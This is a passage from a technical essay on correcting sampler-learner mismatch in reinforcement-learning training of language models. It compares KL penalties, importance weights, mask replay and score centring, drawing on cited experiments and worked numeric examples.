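Away from the target, the penalty does not cancel the drift. At the first step every log-ratio is zero, so the drift is the same as it would be without a penalty. How soon the penalty begins to counter the drift depends on β. In the earlier group, the two correct responses have 500 tokens each and the two incorrect ones have 1,500. If drift has lowered the kept mass by the same factor at every position and changed nothing else, each sampled token has a negative log-ratio, which raises R. Longer responses gain more in total, and this offsets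 their lower reward once their extra 1,000 tokens contribute 1/β nats.

At β = 0.05, that takes 0.02 nats per token, so a kept mass that started at 0.99 has to fall only to 0.97. At β = 0.001, it takes a full nat per token, and the kept mass has to fall to 0.36, long after the text would have degenerated. The smaller penalty, which is common in training on checkable answers, therefore has almost no effect on the early drift. The larger penalty stops the drift in this example, but it does so by making R equal for correct and incorrect responses, so training also stops favouring the correct ones.

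A penalty in a separate loss term does not change the advantages. The net advantage therefore persists while longer responses fail more often, and the penalty has to keep counteracting the push on the learner. Under truncation, a penalty estimated from sampled tokens does not act directly on the discarded tokens, which become more likely when the learner is pushed away from the sampler.

A KL penalty controlled the effects of mismatch in one experiment but did not prevent collapse in another. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 104-billion-parameter model at temperature one, where the mismatch came from numerical differences between the engine and the trainer. Without a penalty, those differences grew, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. A k3 loss with β = 0.0001 kept the differences, entropy and reward under control. Pan used a penalty ten times as strong with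 a sampler at T = 0.8 that also lagged behind the learner, and without importance weights the cooler sampler only postponed the collapse. A weak penalty may be enough to contain initially small rounding errors, but sampling at T = 0.8 creates a substantial mismatch from the first step.

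## What each correction restores, and which policy it leaves regularised

Mismatch drift occurs because the sampler differs from the distribution that training updates. A trainer can correct the samples so that they count as if they came from the learner, or change the learner's probabilities to match the sampler. Either can stabilise a run, but they optimise different objectives.

### Importance weights with a tempered sampler

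Importance weights correct the samples. For a whole response, the weight is the product of the token ratios:

W(y) = π(y)/μ(y) = Π_t π(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / μ(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})

Multiplying by W turns an average under μ into an average under π:

E_μ[W(y) · (R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)] = E_π[(R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y)] = ∇J

Whole-response weights require a sampler that can draw every response the learner can. A tempered sampler meets this requirement, so the weights fully restore the temperature-one objective. The weighted average of the log-ratio is again KL(π‖π_ref), and the baseline no longer affects the expected update. That update follows the gradient of J even if the network cannot represent the Gibbs target.

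Weighting the samples increases variance. If every position has the five-token reference distribution and the sampler uses T = 0.7, the average squared weight is 1.14 for one token, 13 for 20 tokens and about 350,000 for 100. By a common rule of thumb, the average squared weight is the number of weighted samples that carry as much information as one sample from the learner. A hot sampler is easier to correct. At T = 1.2, the average squared weight for 100 tokens is 6.6, because no token's weight exceeds 1.11. A cool sampler gives rare tokens very large weights, and at T = 0.5 every token in the vocabulary contributes equally to the average squared weight, however improbable it is. Almost none of those rare tokens appear in a real run, so the logged weights can look harmless even though the estimate is missing those tokens' contributions.

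Trainers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, explains that this lowers the variance but adds a bias that can grow with the square of the response length. Token weights correct the choice of the next token, but the sampler still determines which prefixes occur and how responses continue. In the two-token model with T = 0.5, suppose the reward is 1 for ab, 0.1 for bb and 0 for the other responses. If the learner finishes the response, the average reward is 0.10 after a and 0.05 after b. If the sampler finishes it, the average after a falls to 0.012, so training with token weights favours b as the first token.

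With a KL penalty, this error need not move the target. After a prefix s, the expected update to token v's logit is proportional to

π(v | s) · (Q(s, v) − Σ_u π(u | s) · Q(s, u))

where Q(s, v) is the average penalised reward R when the sampler continues after v. The update is zero for every token only if Q is the same for all of them. Working backwards from the last token, this makes R the same for every response, which happens only at the Gibbs target. Exact token weights therefore keep that target as the only stationary policy that leaves every response possible, and they do so with any constant baseline. The argument assumes separate logits for every prefix and a reward that includes the whole response's log-ratio. Without a penalty, the sampler's continuations can still affect where training ends.

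Capping the weights makes the baseline matter again. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025) proposed capped weights, known as truncated importance sampling, to correct for numerical differences between the engine and the trainer. Li gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for token weights. In the five-token example at T = 0.7, the rewarded token has a weight of 2.7 and the fifth token has a weight of 4.8. A cap of 2 reduces both, and a constant advantage of 1 still lowers the rewarded token's logit by 0.009 per unit of step size, compared with 0.025 without weights.

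The code must also treat the weight as a constant when it differentiates the policy-gradient loss. Otherwise, as Li shows, the gradient gains a term log π · ∇W that is unrelated to J. DeepSeek does differentiate the weight in its weighted k3. The two rules are consistent because the weighted k3 estimates the divergence itself, so the code needs its full derivative, whereas log π appears in the policy-gradient loss only to produce the score.

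### Pan's cooled sampler

Pan tested token-level importance weights, capped at 2, with a sampler at T = 0.8, while the learner, the reference and the k3 penalty stayed at T = 1. The importance weights used the tempered probabilities. The sampler copied the learner's parameters only at fixed intervals. β was 0.001, and each run lasted 300 steps. The table gives each run's final accuracy on GSM8K.

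| Model | Sampler | Importance weights | Refresh interval | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | T = 1 | Yes | 96 | 86.1%, 86.0%, 86.4% |
| 1.5B | T = 0.8 | Yes | 96 | 85.6%, 86.0%, 86.5% |
| 1.5B | T = 0.8 | No | 96 | 3%, 35%, 29% |
| 1.5B | T = 1 | Yes | 192 | 61%, 59%, 47% |
| 1.5B | T = 0.8 | Yes | 192 | 84.8%, 85.7%, 85.9% |
| 1.5B | T = 0.8, learner tied to 0.8 | Yes | 192 | 84.3% |
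| 7B | T = 1 | Yes | 144 | 68%, 81% |
| 7B | T = 0.8 | Yes | 144 | 92%, 93% |

With a refresh interval of 192, the uncooled runs reached about 81% and then collapsed around step 190, shortly before the sampler would have been updated. Cooling prevented the collapse in all three seeds. The tied control was also stable, so the benefit seems to come from the cooler samples and not from keeping the learner at temperature one. Cooling without importance weights appeared stable for about a hundred steps before it failed.

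With a refresh interval of 192 steps, the uncooled run degraded at step 120 and the cooled one at step 180, so Pan predicted that an interval of 144 would be safe only with cooling. In the 7-billion-parameter runs that tested this, both uncooled runs degraded before their first refresh and both cooled runs reached it without degrading. One cooled run degraded in its second cycle but recovered.

A hot sampler was harder to correct, although the weights alone suggest it should be easier. Pan's explanation is that the learner's probabilities change fastest on unlikely tokens, which a cooler sampler draws less often. At step 110, the divergence between learner and sampler was 0.05 to 0.06 nats per token in the cooled 1.5-billion-parameter runs and 0.12 to 0.13 in the uncooled ones. Lowering the learning rate also prevented the collapse, but the model learned less. Averaged over the last five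 evaluations and two seeds, the two reduced learning rates gave 82.4% and 78.9%, compared with 85.7% with cooling.

Cooling did not always prevent degradation, which occurred at every temperature from 0.6 to 1 when the interval was 288. On harder problems from the MATH dataset, with the learning rate doubled, cooling slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The cooled runs ended at 41% and 39%, and the uncooled runs at 0% and 59%. Lowering the temperature below 0.8 did not help, and raising it late in training caused a collapse in one run. All runs used one model family and mathematics problems.

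Pan describes the learner's objective as unchanged, which is true of the reward term, apart from the bias from capping the token weights, but less clear for the penalty. By Pan's description, the weight multiplies only the policy-gradient loss, so the k3 penalty remains an unweighted average over cooled samples. In the five-token example, such a penalty leads to a different policy at each sampling temperature. This hardly matters at β = 0.001, but a run with a strong penalty would need weights on both terms.

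### Why weights cannot restore truncated tokens

Under truncation, the reward term has the same problem as DeepSeek's weighted k3. On the kept set S, μ(v) = π(v)/π(S), so every importance weight π(v)/μ(v) equals the constant π(S). The weights only rescale the samples and cannot recover the true gradient's terms for discarded tokens, which the sampler never draws.

The drift also survives importance weighting. If the advantage is a constant c and S is fixed, the weighted update reduces to c · ∇π(S), which raises or lowers the kept mass without evidence about any particular token. Without weights, the drift is c · ∇log π(S), which is larger by a factor of 1/π(S). At a kept mass of 0.99, exact weights leave 99% of the drift, close to the 98% that Wang and colleagues measured. The surviving drift is also consistent with the 300-step TRL comparison, in which entropy ended far higher with importance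 weights than with a renormalised learner. If the engine also applies a temperature, the weights remove the part of the drift due to temperature and leave c · ∇π(S).

Under truncation, whole-response weights correspond to an unusual objective. With fixed kept sets and no penalty, they give the gradient of the learner's expected reward, with the baseline b as the reward for every response the sampler cannot draw. If b is 0.5, correct and nonsensical answers outside the kept sets both receive 0.5. Long responses would hardly affect the update, because the weight is also the product of the kept masses. At a kept mass of 0.99 per token, the weight is 0.0066 for a response of 500 tokens and about two billionths for one of 2,000.

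### Replaying the sampler's mask

The alternative is mask replay, which restricts the learner to the tokens the sampler could have drawn. *DeepSeek-V3.2* calls this Keep Sampling Mask. DeepSeek wanted truncation because it keeps extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets, but found that the mismatch between the tokens available to the sampler and to the learner destabilised training. It reports that combining top-p sampling with the mask preserved language consistency, but gives no figures.

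Microsoft AI (2026) adopted the method for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model built on a trillion-parameter base model. The trainer sets the logits of excluded tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Without this mask, the mismatch could make training diverge within a few steps. Replaying the mask substantially reduced the divergence between policies. The recipe also adjusts its clipping to hold entropy near 0.3 nats, so the mask is not the only reason for the full run's stability.

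At temperature one, the masked learner matches the sampler until the first update. After that, their probabilities differ, but they can still produce the same tokens, so importance weights can correct the difference. At other temperatures, the trainer must also divide the learner's logits by the temperature.

MAI-Thinking-1's objective has no KL term, so there is no reference to mask. DeepSeek does not specify whether it masks its reference. This matters if the KL penalty covers the whole response, because an unmasked reference discourages passages in which truncation removes a lot of the reference's probability. Masking the reference with the learner's kept set avoids this.

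Microsoft AI notes that storing and replaying masks adds overhead. A mask with one bit for each of 152,000 vocabulary tokens takes 19 kilobytes per position, or about 640 gigabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,768 tokens. With top-k 20, a list of the kept tokens would take under 3 gigabytes. Recomputing the kept set, as NVIDIA's NeMo-RL does, avoids this storage but can exclude a token that the sampler drew.

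### Score centring

Marek and Ryabinin remove drift by changing the score. Their method, score centring, subtracts the score's average under the sampler at each prefix:

∇log π(v) − E_μ[∇log π]

The result averages to zero under μ, so a constant advantage has no expected effect, whatever the mismatch.

For a truncated sampler at temperature one, this is the same as renormalising the learner. With S fixed,

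E_μ[∇log π] = Σ_{v in S} ∇π(v)/π(S) = ∇log π(S)

and log π_S(v) = log π(v) − log π(S), so the centred score is exactly ∇log π_S(v). The two methods give the same update for every sampled token, not just on average, as long as the learner has not changed since sampling.

With a tempered sampler μ, the centred score is 1 − μ(v) at the sampled token's logit and −μ(u) at every other logit. A learner that divides its logits by T has the same score divided by T. Score centring therefore follows the gradient of the tempered policy's expected reward, multiplied by T, even though the code never tempers the learner. It removes drift but does not restore the temperature-one reward gradient.

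The penalty can still return training to the temperature-one target, because the log-probabilities it uses determine which policy is regularised. If the reward includes the ordinary log-ratio, log π − log π_ref, the centred update after prefix s is proportional to μ(v | s) · (Q(s, v) − E_μ[Q]). As with exact token weights, the update is zero everywhere only at the ordinary Gibbs target. If the log-ratio uses the tempered learner's log-probabilities instead, training approaches a tied-temperature target.

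Marek and Ryabinin tested the method on numerical and stale mismatch, without a KL penalty or truncation. Their largest experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems while the sampler stored its numbers at reduced precision. At the mildest setting, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% training accuracy. When the sampler also stored its attention cache in 4-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52% and capped importance weights reached 51%. At the harshest setting, score centring reached 30%, capped weights reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. At the two harsher settings, score centring was run with four or five seeds and capped weights with three or four, but most other methods were run with one.

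Combining score centring with importance weights worked best for a small model whose sampler was updated only every 64 steps. Score centring removes the drift but still measures the link between tokens and rewards under the sampler, and that link becomes less relevant as the learner moves away from the sampler.

Storing every token's probability at every position would take about 20 terabytes for a batch of 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the 128 most likely tokens and approximate the rest with the learner's rescaled tail. This approximation matched full centring in their tests. With top-k 20 it would be exact, because tokens outside the stored set have zero probability under the sampler.

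### Regularized Score Centering

In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimated the average score from extra tokens drawn from the sampler at the same prefix. Every version they tested outperformed the 128-token approximation in the final evaluation, though the mathematics comparisons used one seed per method. The disagreement over the approximation does not arise when a truncated sampler keeps at most 128 tokens.

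Their main concern is that score centring values each token by how the sampler would finish the response. This can mislead the learner once it would finish differently, especially when actions change what happens later. They therefore add a penalty β · KL(π‖μ) at each prefix, which keeps the learner near the sampler. With a further limit on how far any token's probability may move, the target of one round is

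π*(v | s) ∝ μ(v | s) · exp(A^μ(s, v)/β)

where A^μ is the advantage of v when the sampler continues the response.

This has the same form as the Gibbs target, but with the sampler in place of the frozen reference. Each refresh of the sampler changes the reference, so the penalty limits how far the learner moves in one round but does not preserve the original model's behaviour. Bai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, repeated rounds approach the success rate of picking the best of N initial responses.

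The method helped most on tasks where an agent acts in an environment. In BabyAI, a navigation game, the version with capped importance weights scored about 18%, compared with 1.8% for the strongest method outside its family. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 74.8%, compared with 52.2% for score centring with capped weights. But it tied with another baseline that combined importance weights and clipping. On mathematics with a dense model, the penalty changed final accuracy by less than one percentage point.

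With a tempered sampler, the penalty pulls the learner towards μ when the rewards carry no signal, and each refresh then applies the temperature again. Repeated rounds would sharpen the policy when T is below one and flatten it when T is above one. Using the sampler's probabilities at temperature one as the reference would avoid this, and Bai and colleagues' formulation allows a separate reference.

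Truncation makes the penalty itself, KL(π‖μ), infinite. The estimate computed in code would still be finite, hiding the problem, because Bai and colleagues use (π/μ) · log(π/μ), which equals π(S) · log π(S) on every kept token. At a kept mass of 0.95, the estimate is −0.049. Its gradient pushes probability into the kept set only as strongly as a constant advantage of 0.051 · β would under importance weighting. A trainer could mask the learner to make the divergence finite, but the penalty would then not cover the discarded tokens.

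### Which policy to regularise

A developer must decide whether the objective should describe the learner at temperature one, the policy that generates the training responses, or the policy users will get. When β is very small and answers can be checked, all three objectives mainly favour correct responses, provided the sampler can draw some. With a stronger penalty, the choice also affects the probabilities of ordinary responses.

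Keeping the objective at temperature one means that β has the same meaning under any sampling settings, the target always uses the reference's own probabilities, and the trained model is not tied to one deployment setting. The simplest way to keep this objective is to sample at temperature one without truncation, as *Stale but Stable* did. The next best option is a tempered sampler with importance weights, and Pan's results give a reason to use one when the sampler lags behind the policy being trained.

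The argument against sampling without truncation is that unlikely tokens can damage long responses. Microsoft AI found that as responses grew longer, foreign-language words began to appear in the model's reasoning, coinciding with spikes in the divergence between engine and trainer. Top-p sampling helped, but a reward for consistent language was about as effective. That reward leaves every token available, so it is compatible with the temperature-one objective.

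Training the distribution that is sampled avoids large importance weights and gives a correct policy gradient with any baseline. It is the natural choice for a team that wants to keep truncation, because importance weights cannot recover the discarded tokens. But changing T then also changes the effective penalty, and changing top-p changes which responses the objective covers.

The argument for training the deployed policy is that its responses are the ones that matter. A penalty on the temperature-one learner does not limit how far a service that samples at T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 moves from the reference. Sampling with those settings during training would fix this, but would find fewer rare correct answers because the distribution is sharper.

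The training sampler can also be broader than the deployed policy. If the engine samples the full distribution and the objective is defined on its truncated version, the importance weight is 1/π(S) for a kept token and zero for a discarded one. Every weight is finite because the sampler covers every token the deployed policy can produce. The weights have to apply to individual tokens, because whole-response weights would be zero for almost every response. With a kept mass π(S) of 0.99 at each token, only about two in a billion responses of 2,000 tokens contain no discarded token. Token weights still leave the distribution of prefixes uncorrected, although training on what follows an occasional unlikely token may teach the model to recover from one.

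The weakness of this choice is that deployment settings change. A company can fix them for its own service, but people who download an open model can sample it however they like. A learner trained only through a mask has the same weakness, because its behaviour on discarded tokens is largely untrained.

The total probability of the tokens outside the kept set, the tail, is probably not the main danger. With separate logits and a fixed kept set, each masked update leaves the sum of the kept logits unchanged, which limits how much the tail can grow. In the five-token example with top-p 0.9, the tail starts at 0.05. If the second token earns the reward, masked training moves the tail to 0.013, and no outcome could raise it above 0.063. Shared parameters weaken this limit in a real network, but ordinary sharpening tends to shrink the tail.

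Training with the mask does not teach the model how to choose among tail tokens or how to continue after one. A long response sampled without truncation will usually contain a few tail tokens, and after the first one the model is continuing a prefix that training never sampled. Pretraining gives the model some ability to recover, but a developer who trains with a mask should still evaluate the model without truncation before releasing its weights.
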